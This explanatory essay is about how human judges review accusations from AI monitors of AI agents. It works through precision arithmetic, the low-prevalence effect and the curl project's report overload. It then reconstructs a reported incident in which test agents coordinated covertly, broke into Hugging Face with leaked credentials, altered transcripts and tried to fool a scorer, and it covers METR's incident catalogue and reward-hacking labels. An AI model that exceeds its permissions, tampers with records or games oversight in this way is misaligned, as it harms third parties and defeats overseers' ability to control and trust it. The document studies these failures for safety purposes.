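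In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) give a small example of judgements that may have converged in this way. They asked ChatGPT 5.1 to write a critique, without a rating, of a paper that a machine learning conference had rejected. Four people then rated the paper from that critique, giving it 5, 5, 5 and 6 on a scale where 5 is just below the standard for acceptance and 6 just above. The conference's four reviewers, who had read the paper, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

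Wang and colleagues suggest that the critique's long list of strengths and weaknesses may have anchored all four people near the borderline. The critique may have influenced them by determining which points they considered. They don't seem to have simply adopted the AI's opinion, because the AI gave the paper an 8 when rating it from the same critique. Two of the four also consulted the paper itself, and both gave it a 5.

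One paper and four new raters are far too few to establish anchoring, and the raters might have agreed just as closely after reading the paper without a critique. Unlike the new raters, the original reviewers had also seen the paper's authors reply to their criticisms. Nobody knows what rating the paper deserved, so the new raters' narrower range could be an improvement or a shared error. All four found the work easier than ordinary reviewing, and three thought it improved their judgement. The fourth, one of the two who consulted the paper, thought it made their judgement worse and worried that the AI's critique might be biased.

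## What rare dangers and many false alarms do to the judges

In the debate experiments, half of the claims people judged were true. Dangerous acts will usually be much rarer in a company's transcripts, because AI agents mostly do ordinary work. When they are rare enough, even a good watchdog makes mostly false accusations, and judges who did well on a balanced test may uphold more false accusations than true ones.

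### Nine true accusations among a thousand

In an illustrative example, an actor completes a million tasks, and 10 of them include a dangerous act, so the base rate is 1 in 100,000. The watchdog reports 90% of the dangerous tasks and 0.1% of the harmless ones, which gives 9 true accusations and about 1,000 false ones. If the judges spend half an hour on each accusation, they need about 505 hours to read them all. Checking every task at that rate would take 500,000 hours, so the watchdog saves nearly all of the work, but only 0.9% of its accusations are true.

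Suppose the judges uphold 90% of true accusations and 5% of false ones. They would uphold about 8 true accusations and 50 false ones, so only 14% of upheld accusations would be true. On a test with equal numbers of true and false accusations, the same judges would reach 95%.

The general rule is easiest to write in odds:

true : false among upheld accusations = (true : false among all accusations) × s/f

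Here s/f is 0.90/0.05, or 18. Multiplying 9 : 1,000 by 18 gives 162 : 1,000, which is the 14%. Raising the true-uphold rate, s, to 100% would increase that share to only 15%. Cutting the false-uphold rate, f, from 5% to 0.5% would increase it to 62%.

The experiments described so far give little evidence that judges can uphold as few as 0.5% of false accusations. The programming experts who checked arguments for Recchia and colleagues accepted 8.4% of those with the wrong conclusion. At their rates, 9% of upheld accusations in this example would be true. At the rates of the New York judges who consulted a single human adviser (s = 0.88 and f = 0.40), the figure would be 2%. Even if judges did reach 0.5%, they would have to reject about 600 false accusations in a row before a developer could be 95% confident of it.

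A watchdog's precision depends on the base rate too. If 1 task in 100 were dangerous, the same watchdog would have a precision of 90%. A developer who tests it on material full of planted dangers may therefore expect a much higher share of correct accusations than the judges will get. Precision also falls as training makes the actor safer, because fewer real dangers remain.

These numbers harm the watchdog's training more than the actor's. The actor still has a strong incentive to avoid danger, because a dangerous act has an 81% chance of being reported and penalised, while a harmless one has a 0.005% chance. But if the penalty for a rejected accusation equals the reward for an upheld one, the watchdog loses almost 0.9 points on average for each accusation of this quality, and training pushes it to report only dangers it is at least 53% sure of. A developer who wants it to keep making such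 unlikely accusations has to cut the penalty to below about 0.06 points. Below about 0.05, though, the watchdog gains on average even from accusations it is certain are false.

### How people judge when real cases are rare

The calculation treats s and f as fixed, but people may judge differently when true cases become rare. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%. This raised the share of targets people missed from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies found the same effect in searches for letters, road hazards and signs of cancer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes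 that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and American airport screeners.

True accusations are about as rare in the example as targets were in that experiment. Cancer is even rarer in breast screening, at three or four cases per 1,000 women in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

When targets are rare, people mainly become more willing to answer "no", so they miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms. They don't seem to get worse at telling targets from harmless objects. They also answer "no" faster and look at fewer objects in each image, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes.

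Such a shift would partly help the judges in the example. Signal detection theory, the standard model of these decisions, treats the strength of the evidence for true and false cases as two overlapping bell curves. A person answers "yes" when the evidence is stronger than some threshold. If the curves are equally wide and the judges raise their threshold until s falls from 90% to 70%, f falls from 5% to about 0.8%. They then uphold 6.3 true accusations and 8.2 false ones, so 44% of upheld accusations are true instead of 14%. They also miss about two more dangers, so whether the shift is worthwhile depends on how bad the dangers are.

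Judging an accusation differs from searching a bag, because the watchdog has already pointed to the suspicious act. But the effect also appears when people only classify what is in front of them, as in matching faces or identifying skin lesions. In those tasks, the effect depends on feedback, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). People who learn after each answer whether they were right become more reluctant to say "yes" as true cases get rarer. Without feedback, the effect may disappear, and in some classification tasks it reverses, as people widen their idea of what counts as a true case.

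Judges of a watchdog's accusations will seldom learn whether they were right, because the scheme is meant for cases where nobody knows the truth. So they might drift the other way and, after weeks of harmless transcripts, start to call mildly odd behaviour dangerous. In the example, a rise in f from 5% to 10% would double the number of false accusations upheld, from 50 to 100. The evidence for this drift is weaker than the evidence for missed targets. Caruso and colleagues report that in searches for road hazards and abnormal blood cells, withholding feedback removed people's reluctance to say "yes" but did not reliably make them say it too often.

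Some dangers may be far rarer than average. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study of a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So a judge who sees a true accusation about deleted files every week might still dismiss the first true accusation about tampering with another model's training data.

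People's tendency to miss rare targets is also hard to correct. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe and other researchers later tried seven remedies, and that only one helped people find more of the rare targets, though it also led to more false alarms.

### Too many plausible reports: the curl project

Frequent false alarms can also wear people down until they respond slowly or not at all, a problem known in hospitals and security monitoring as alarm fatigue. The judges in the example would also be short of time if they had 100 hours instead of the 505 they need. They could then spend six minutes on each accusation, or read a random fifth of them properly and leave about seven of the nine true ones unread.

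The maintainers of curl, a free program and library for transferring data over networks, have faced this problem in practice. They roughly estimate that curl has thirty billion installations. Its security team decides whether each reported vulnerability is real, much as a judge rules on an accusation. In 2019 the project began paying a bounty for genuine vulnerabilities, and by the summer of 2025 it had paid just over $90,000 for 81 of them.

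By 2025, people were using AI to write vulnerability reports. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop" and that only about 5% of all reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Each report took three or four of the security team's seven members half an hour to three hours each. At those rates, the team spent 30 to 240 hours per genuine vulnerability, although some members had perhaps three hours a week for the work.

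The bounty rewarded a successful report and hardly penalised a failed one, so even a very doubtful report was worth sending. HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, lowered the reputation of users whose reports failed, but they could open new accounts. According to the Linux news site LWN, Stenberg required people to declare whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. He also tried bans and public shaming. In January 2026, the project received seven reports within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. The project ended the bounty.

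The reports then improved. In April 2026, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem and that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to 15% or 16%, at least as high as in 2024. Almost every report now involved AI. Better models and the end of the cash reward may both have contributed, but his figures can't separate their effects.

Better reports did not lighten the team's work, because far more of them arrived. The project received about two a week in the first half of 2025 and more than one a day by May 2026, when Stenberg published *The pressure* (2026). At 5% precision, two reports a week include 1.9 that are not vulnerabilities, while seven a week at 15% include about six. The reports were also long and detailed, and Stenberg was spending almost all his days on them. That month, 18 arrived within 24 hours, he wrote in *[Daniel's week]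 May 18, 2026*. Two years earlier, the project had taken two months to receive that many. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July so that they could rest.

Even strong AI tools had low precision on curl. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan with Claude Mythos Preview that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's team spent several hours on them and agreed with one, of low severity. Reviewers had confirmed about 90% of the Mythos findings they checked in other widely used software. Five claims are too few for a firm comparison, but a lower rate for curl would be unsurprising, because other AI tools had already prompted between two and three hundred fixes and there was less left to find.

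A larger batch came in November, when Anthropic's OSS Scanner service sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities, rating all but one as low in severity. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and decided three were not bugs. The remaining claim had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described. In all, 91% of the reports described a real fault, but only 11% described a vulnerability. A watchdog that finds real oddities and calls them all dangerous would likewise leave its judges to sort the dangerous ones from the rest.

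By this time, the maintainers had deliberately raised their standard for calling something a vulnerability, which explains part of the low figure. The change resembles the stricter threshold in the search experiments. Stenberg's reason was that many reports relied on combinations of options nobody would use, so treating them as vulnerabilities protected no one. Because of overload, the project also asked people to submit less serious reports in public from 26 October, partly so that outsiders could share the work.

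But the team could not safely ignore the reports. In the autumn of 2026, one of them revealed a high-severity flaw, the first in curl since 2023, and Stenberg (2026) announced that the project would release its next version several weeks early to fix it. If such a report had arrived in early July, it could have waited a month.

A company using a watchdog has some advantages over curl. It can penalise false accusations without worrying that the watchdog will return under a new name, and it can limit how many accusations reach the judges. But curl's maintainers knew the code well and often had a working demonstration of the fault, and the number of reports still overwhelmed them.

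### Accusing only when nearly certain

One answer is to use a high-precision watchdog, whose accusations are so rare and reliable that a single one justifies stopping the actor and investigating. In the example, if people are to act on accusations without judging them and be right 90% of the time, the watchdog can make only one false accusation for every nine true ones. That means falsely reporting no more than one in a million harmless tasks, a thousandth of the earlier rate. With judges whose s/f is 18, the watchdog needs a precision of only one third for 90% of upheld accusations to be true, because odds of 1 : 2 multiplied by 18 are 9 : 1. It could then falsely report about one harmless task in 55,000.

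These figures assume that the watchdog still catches 90% of dangers. If its developer only raises the threshold for an accusation, it will catch fewer. The table below applies the two-bell-curve model to the watchdog, keeping its ability to tell danger from safety constant. The judges have s = 0.90 and f = 0.05 throughout.

| Harmless tasks reported | True accusations | False accusations | Precision | Judges' hours | True accusations upheld | Share of upheld accusations that are true |
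|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.0 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 505 | 8.1 | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.4 | 100 | 7% | 54 | 6.7 | 57% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5.4 | 10 | 35% | 8 | 4.9 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 1 | 78% | 2 | 3.2 | 98% |

In the third row, the judges work for one day instead of three months. Their verdicts are mostly right, but about half of the dangerous acts go unpunished. How much that matters depends on the danger. If one actor committed all ten dangerous acts, and the watchdog's chances of catching each were independent, there would be a 98% chance of at least one upheld accusation even with the watchdog in the last row. People could then stop the actor and examine the rest of its work. But if a single act could do irreversible harm, the same watchdog and judges would miss it about two times in three.

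Very high precision may also make judges less careful. A judge who upholds every accusation from a watchdog with 90% precision will be right nine times in ten, and so has little reason to check any of them. This over-reliance could do harm if the watchdog's precision later fell.

Low-precision watchdogs can still be useful if another AI filters their accusations before people see them. Suppose a second watchdog passes on 90% of the true accusations in the example and 1% of the false ones. The judges then receive 8.1 true accusations and 10 false ones, which take about nine hours to read. Of the accusations they uphold, 94% are true, and these cover 7.3 of the 10 dangers, compared with 4.9 in the third row of the table. But this assumes that the two watchdogs rarely mistake the same harmless acts for dangerous ones. If they had similar training and the second passed on 20% of the false accusations,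 the judges would receive 200 false accusations, and only 42% of the accusations they upheld would be true.

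## Reconstructing long and complex AI behaviour: the Hugging Face investigation

The half hour spent on each accusation in the last example may be enough to check one deleted file, but it is not enough when hundreds of agents each do a small part of something dangerous and leave more text than anyone can read. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, tried to reconstruct such a case after the event, an attack on the company Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. No watchdog had accused the agents, and no verdict rewarded or penalised an AI. There was also no ground truth, so we can't get values for s and f from the inquiry. It is evidence of how much skilled people could establish from a very large record, and of how much they had to take on trust.

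On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found how to exchange messages through a system that supplied them with software. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the permitted way, and they began looking together for ways to cheat. On 10 July they found login credentials exposed on the internet for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The next day they broke into its servers, and about 700 agents took part before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents also downloaded four of the company's private code repositories. OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face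 made it public.

### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions about what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together. They then spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and questioned nine of its researchers.

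By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). If the average were three million tokens, or roughly 2.25 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours to read one transcript and almost 200,000 hours, about a century of full-time work, to read them all.

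The investigators also had a copy of the agents' message board, which contained 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files. They recovered about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages from these entries. Those messages alone would take 175 hours to read at ten seconds each. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 worth of API credits that OpenAI provided free.

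### How they sampled, classified and checked

The investigators needed to know whether the transcripts covered most of what had happened. They tested this against the message board, which was a separate record. They drew 100 messages from the board at random and had an AI agent search the transcripts for where an agent had written each one.

| Visit in 2026 | Transcripts available | Sampled messages matched to an author |
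|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | about 80, then about 285 | not yet tested |
| 5–6 August | about 285 | 3 of the 15 that concerned the attack |
| 15–16 August | about 1,300 | 99 of 100, of which 93 to the exact action |

OpenAI repeated the August test on about 300 messages concerning the attack and matched a quarter of them. By then, the investigators had written two drafts using transcripts that covered less than a third of the relevant activity. OpenAI had chosen those transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion.

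From the last test, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their transcripts produced "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, since one miss in 100 is also compatible with a true share of about 95%. But they estimated that the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of the activity, because many transcripts were missing short stretches or ended early.

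To find particular kinds of behaviour, the investigators ran what they called classifier sweeps:

1. GPT-5.6 Sol read each transcript in sections. It listed the entries that best showed the behaviour, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5.
2. An AI analyst read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, returned to some of the transcripts and wrote a report.
3. The investigators read the report and checked as many of the underlying passages as they could.

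The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full set. One searched for agents that had tried to warn a human about the cheating or the attack. It returned ten cases, but only three to six were real, and in those the agent considered sending a warning but did not send one. Reviewing these cases was close to a judge's task, because the investigators had ten specific claims and a passage to check for each.

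The investigators had no time to read and incorporate much of the analysis that other sweeps produced on large joint projects and team structures. AI had removed the need to read every transcript, but people still had to read the AI's analysis of the transcripts.

The investigators could verify their reconstruction of the order of events more easily than their answers to questions about motive or deception, for which they had no ground truth. OpenAI could supply the approximate start and end of each transcript but not the time of every action, so the investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. To test this method, they hid known times and tried to recover them from the times on either side. In about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, although the largest was around nine hours. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions,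 and the estimates were within a few minutes.

### Unreliable assistants

Wijk and colleagues describe their AI analysts as "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and failed to highlight the most important findings.

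The investigators checked samples of this work, but they could not read enough of the transcripts to verify every anecdote. They knew they were relying too heavily on AI but could not avoid it. If a thousand pages contained 3,000 claims and 2% were wrong, checking 300 at random would expose about six of the 60 errors. Wijk and colleagues thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes, but they also said that without AI the inquiry would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

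GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Random errors may partly cancel out over many transcripts, but a consistent bias like this does not. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and had described the change misleadingly. The AI analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI analyst to review the case, its assessment was even less accurate, suggesting that the first account might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had obtained approval from other agents on the message board.

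GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, in which about 5% of the agents ran on it and almost all the others ran on an internal research model. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that Sol had lied in its analysis, or that reading about agents helping one another had made it more inclined to protect those agents. They caught no specific lie, but were not confident they would have noticed one. A watchdog may benefit from resembling the AI it monitors, but here the resemblance gave the investigators a reason to doubt Sol's analysis. They had too little time to replace its judgement with their own.

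### Altered and missing records

Unlike the judges in the debate experiments, the investigators had no guarantee that what they read was genuine. Agents had altered parts of at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7% of the set. All the alterations the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise once somebody looked at them.

Finding them was harder. A sweep for deception during the second visit missed them, and the investigators learned of them only on the third. They then designed a sweep specifically to find them. It found the 96 but missed others the investigators knew about, so the true number is probably higher.

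A skilful alteration might leave no trace. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had made any, because they would have expected to see attempts of intermediate skill as well, and saw none. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on searches that had already missed simple cases. The team also found no sign that any agent had succeeded in changing earlier parts of its transcript, though many had wanted to.

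The agents' reasoning about altering transcripts was about an automated scorer that they believed would read them. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents intended to deceive people. But people later used the altered transcripts as evidence, so the changes could have misled them even if they were not the target.

A small share of altered transcripts matters more when an accusation covers many agents, because the accusation then rests on more transcripts. If 7% of transcripts are altered, and these are spread at random, an accusation that rests on 20 transcripts has a 77% chance of including at least one altered transcript, compared with 7% for an accusation that rests on a single transcript. Most of the alterations in this case would not have changed the verdict, but a judge would have to establish that.

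OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. Wijk and colleagues reported altered passages in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both statements can be true if those transcripts came from a different log, or if OpenAI had not observed the same alterations. A judge who receives a transcript as evidence would need to know which explanation applies.

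The message board was also an incomplete record. Agents sometimes communicated elsewhere, though probably not much. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it and could have deleted messages. The investigators thought this unlikely because they had seen agents try to delete messages several times but never succeed, and because the agents had little to gain from it.

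### What the agents did

The firmest findings are the size of the message board, the order of the main events and the fact that the agents coordinated. The investigators could count messages directly, and they matched nearly every message in their final sample to an agent. OpenAI and Hugging Face also held records that would not have changed if an agent had altered its transcript. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack. Hugging Face had also found the address of one of OpenAI's internal systems during its own investigation.

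The messages show agents assigning work, answering questions and telling one another to wait. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through others.

The figure of 700 attackers is less certain because it comes from a sweep by GPT-5.6 Sol, but an error of 50 either way would not change the finding much. The published accounts also differ on smaller details. Wijk and colleagues write that on 10 July an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials, whereas OpenAI reports 14 for what appears to be the same step.

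The investigators didn't understand some basic facts about the coordination until the third visit. Many messages contained the word "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in a joint project. Once they could trace messages to their authors, they found that it was an agent's name, usually the coordinator's. They had also been unsure whether each name on the board belonged to a single agent. A judge with half an hour and a few quoted messages could easily make the same mistakes.

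Wijk and colleagues found projects that no agent could have completed alone, but they could not tell how much this coordination had advanced the agents' aims and how much it had distracted them. They also suspected that their AI analysts had made the agents look more impressive and better organised than they were.

### Why they did it

OpenAI (2026) gave the first public explanation on 21 July, announcing that its models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to their test. It said all the evidence suggested that they were "hyperfocused on finding a solution". Fortune (2026) gave the same motive a week later.

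Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion in August. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they believed, because of a paper about ExploitGym, that a scorer would also read their transcripts and fail them if they had obtained the answer by a forbidden method. Most of them seem to have attacked Hugging Face to learn how this scorer worked so that they could fool it.

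OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the agents could apparently have passed by submitting the answers they already had. An investigator who knew how OpenAI scored the test, but not what the agents believed about it, could easily have misjudged their motive, because there would have been no reason to suspect them of trying to fool a reader of transcripts.

The new explanation is more clear-cut than the data behind it. AI analysts examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and recorded every motive they found. They marked 97 as interested in the scorer, but also 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When they had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and they thought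 the two motives were often hard to separate.

The later account is more convincing than these percentages, partly because agents that could already produce the answers had little reason to steal them. A search also found no agents that shaped their chains of thought to fool the scorer, so what the agents wrote about their aims was probably not staged. But a chain of thought is only the model's written reasoning, and another model had interpreted it.

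OpenAI still wrote in its technical report, published on the same day as the investigators' findings, that the agents had looked to cheat by finding the solutions online. The two groups had access to much of the same evidence and agreed about the attack, but they disagreed about its purpose. If a watchdog had accused the agents of breaking into Hugging Face to steal answers, a judge could have confirmed the break-in and still been unable to decide whether stealing answers was the purpose.

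### Would they do it again?

The inquiry could not establish how general the behaviour was. The agreed questions did not cover whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also had no access to the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had encrypted it and withdrawn it from use. So they could not, for instance, test whether the same agents still cheated when given only solvable tasks.

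OpenAI also reported that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This suggests that agents looked for other routes because they could not solve the tasks, though hard tasks also keep agents working longer, giving them more time to find the board.

OpenAI called the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events. But its review found that agents had improvised a message board during training in May, and that they probed forbidden systems increasingly often during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. OpenAI also reported that, in preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses in its products made such conduct more than 100 times rarer. Wijk and colleagues did not check these claims, so the evidence on whether the attack was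 an outlier comes mostly from OpenAI, whose agents carried it out.

### Who controlled the evidence

Critics argued that an inquiry on these terms was not independent. OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the scope as only the last week of that period. The scope excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also excluded the company's handling of warning signs, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it missed. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. Critics added that investigators who need a company's goodwill to be invited back have a reason to be gentle, and that using Sol as an analyst would fail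 badly if the models were colluding.

Wijk and colleagues conceded part of this. They wrote that they had been aware that they might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. But they stood by their conclusions. They had taken no payment apart from the API credits, and they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it in the text. They also praised the company for inviting them back twice and supplying more data, without which they would have missed the altered transcripts.

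The published findings give this reply some support. They contradict OpenAI's account of the motive and describe alterations the company had played down, so its power to redact did not keep out every unwelcome result. Outsiders still cannot repeat the analysis. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30.

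## Deciding whether confirmed behaviour was dangerous or intended

OpenAI and the outside investigators agreed that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face but disagreed about why. People can also agree on what an AI did and disagree about how dangerous it was. A judge may face both questions, because an accusation claims that an act happened and was dangerous, and may also claim that it was intentional.

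### The alerts before the attack

In its technical report, OpenAI described three occasions in the seven weeks before the attack when its staff noticed what the agents were doing. The warnings came from employees and security tools, not from a watchdog AI.

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something was probing machines on the research network. Responders correctly traced the activity to the ExploitGym test. They found that agents were using the system that supplied their software as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

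The agents then used the system so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. After another alert the next day, responders found signs that the agents had gained administrator-level control. The responders took the system offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face four days later.

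By 27 June, the responders knew which test was responsible and what the agents were doing, but they misjudged how serious it was. Alarm fatigue may have played a part, or they may simply have expected some hostile-looking activity, because ExploitGym asks agents to attack software. In July, part of the problem was that the leaders didn't know what responders had found a week earlier. OpenAI later accepted that some of the early signs could have triggered an earlier response.

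OpenAI says its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That alone might not have helped, since responders had received an alert in June, two weeks before the breach, and let the test continue. A second change addresses that mistake more directly. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Staff could still get this wrong by dismissing real misconduct as a normal part of a hacking test.

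### Three rulings that need different evidence

In the payment example, an agent deleted a check that stops the system from charging customers twice. A judge could make three separate rulings about this:

1. **The act occurred.** The judge can compare the code before and after the change.
2. **It was dangerous.** The judge has to know whether another part of the system prevents double charging, how many customers could be affected and how easily the company could undo the damage. The transcript may contain none of this.
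3. **The agent meant it.** The agent may have mistaken the check for unused code, or it may have recognised the check's purpose and removed it anyway because the task rewarded speed.

The agent's chain of thought may help with the third ruling, but an experiment would help more. Suppose engineers run the same task 20 times and the agent deletes the check in six runs. They then add a comment to the code explaining what the check does and run the task 20 more times. If the agent never deletes the check in the new runs, it probably didn't understand what the check was for in the first set. If the deletion rate were still 30%, the chance of seeing no deletions in 20 runs would be less than one in a thousand. If the agent deletes the check in six runs again, a simple misunderstanding is a poor explanation.

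In real cases too, confirming what a model did may not settle whether the behaviour was dangerous or intended. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes a user who asked an unreleased model to list lakes above a certain size. The model found the correct answer by running a program, but its instructions asked for a citation from the web, so it uploaded a file to the internet without asking the user and cited that file. The upload is on record, but whether it was dangerous depends mostly on what the file contained. Uploading a list of lakes is harmless, though the same action would be harmful if the file listed patients. The model may have been trying to pass off its own work as an outside source, or it may have been following the instruction too literally.

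In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, which would explain the tip without any intent to mislead the police. The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police.

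### Disagreement about how serious the attack was

People who accept that the Hugging Face attack happened assess it very differently. OpenAI called it an outlier. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (quoted in Globaia's *Real-world incident record*). Two experts quoted by Common Dreams called it serious and costly, but "not as severe as a plane crash". The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* placed a group of AI incidents at Level 2 on a loss-of-control scale that runs from Level 0 to Level 4.

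These assessments are partly about different things. The comparison with a plane crash is about the harm the agents did, Cotra was thinking about what later and more secretive groups of agents could do, and OpenAI's description is about how unusual the circumstances were. A judge asked only whether an act was "dangerous" could apply any of these standards, so two careful judges could agree on all the facts and still reach opposite verdicts.

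### METR's catalogue of incidents

METR has tried to grade incidents on a common scale. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted clearly against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives the same number, so the total does not seem to have changed since METR first published the catalogue.

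Each incident gets one score for overreach and another for deception. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), overreach measures how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond what the user intended, and deception measures the steps it took to avoid detection or hide what it had done. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stayed within the limits of the task, and the highest covers those that resisted an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down.

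Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each tier. It scores overreach by how hard it would have been for a person to do the same thing, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection.

The scores don't directly measure danger. Within a tier, an agent that breaks into an empty test server in an ingenious way could score higher for overreach than one that deletes a company's only backup with an ordinary command. Overreach also has to be knowing, so the score includes a judgement about intent. Someone who thinks the agent was confused would have to reject the score, even if they agreed about everything the agent did.

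METR also could use only the incidents it could find. Eighteen came from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 solutions it considered cheating and picked the most interesting ones in a quick review. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models, and companies shared the last two anonymously. Anthropic's large share may mean only that it publishes more about its models than other companies. METR warns that many public descriptions contain little information, which makes them harder to grade, and that companies may have missed or withheld worse cases.

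### Labelling transcripts

METR had earlier tried to produce consistent labels for a different purpose. It was using AI monitors to look for cheating in its tests but had no reliable examples to check the monitors against, so it collected the 10,919 transcripts described in *MALT* (2025). Most of the labels concern reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by bypassing the rules of a task, or sandbagging, where it deliberately performs below its ability.

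Contractors and METR staff reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts. They confirmed that 1,014 were harmless and 1,676 showed some labelled behaviour. METR had deliberately produced 1,505 of those 1,676, mainly by instructing models to misbehave. It presumed that the remaining 8,229 transcripts were harmless and estimated that 6% of these "harmless" labels were wrong. That would be about 490 transcripts, nearly three times the 171 confirmed cases that METR had not deliberately produced.

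A 6% error rate does not measure how often two reviewers would agree on a difficult case. METR labelled a transcript if the model attempted a behaviour, even if it failed, and said that an attempt can be ambiguous. In one run, a model gave up on a task after using half of the text it was allowed to produce, although people and other models had managed the same task. The early stop is easy to confirm, but the model might have been sandbagging or might have wrongly concluded that it could not succeed. METR notes that models can fit some of its labels for entirely harmless reasons.

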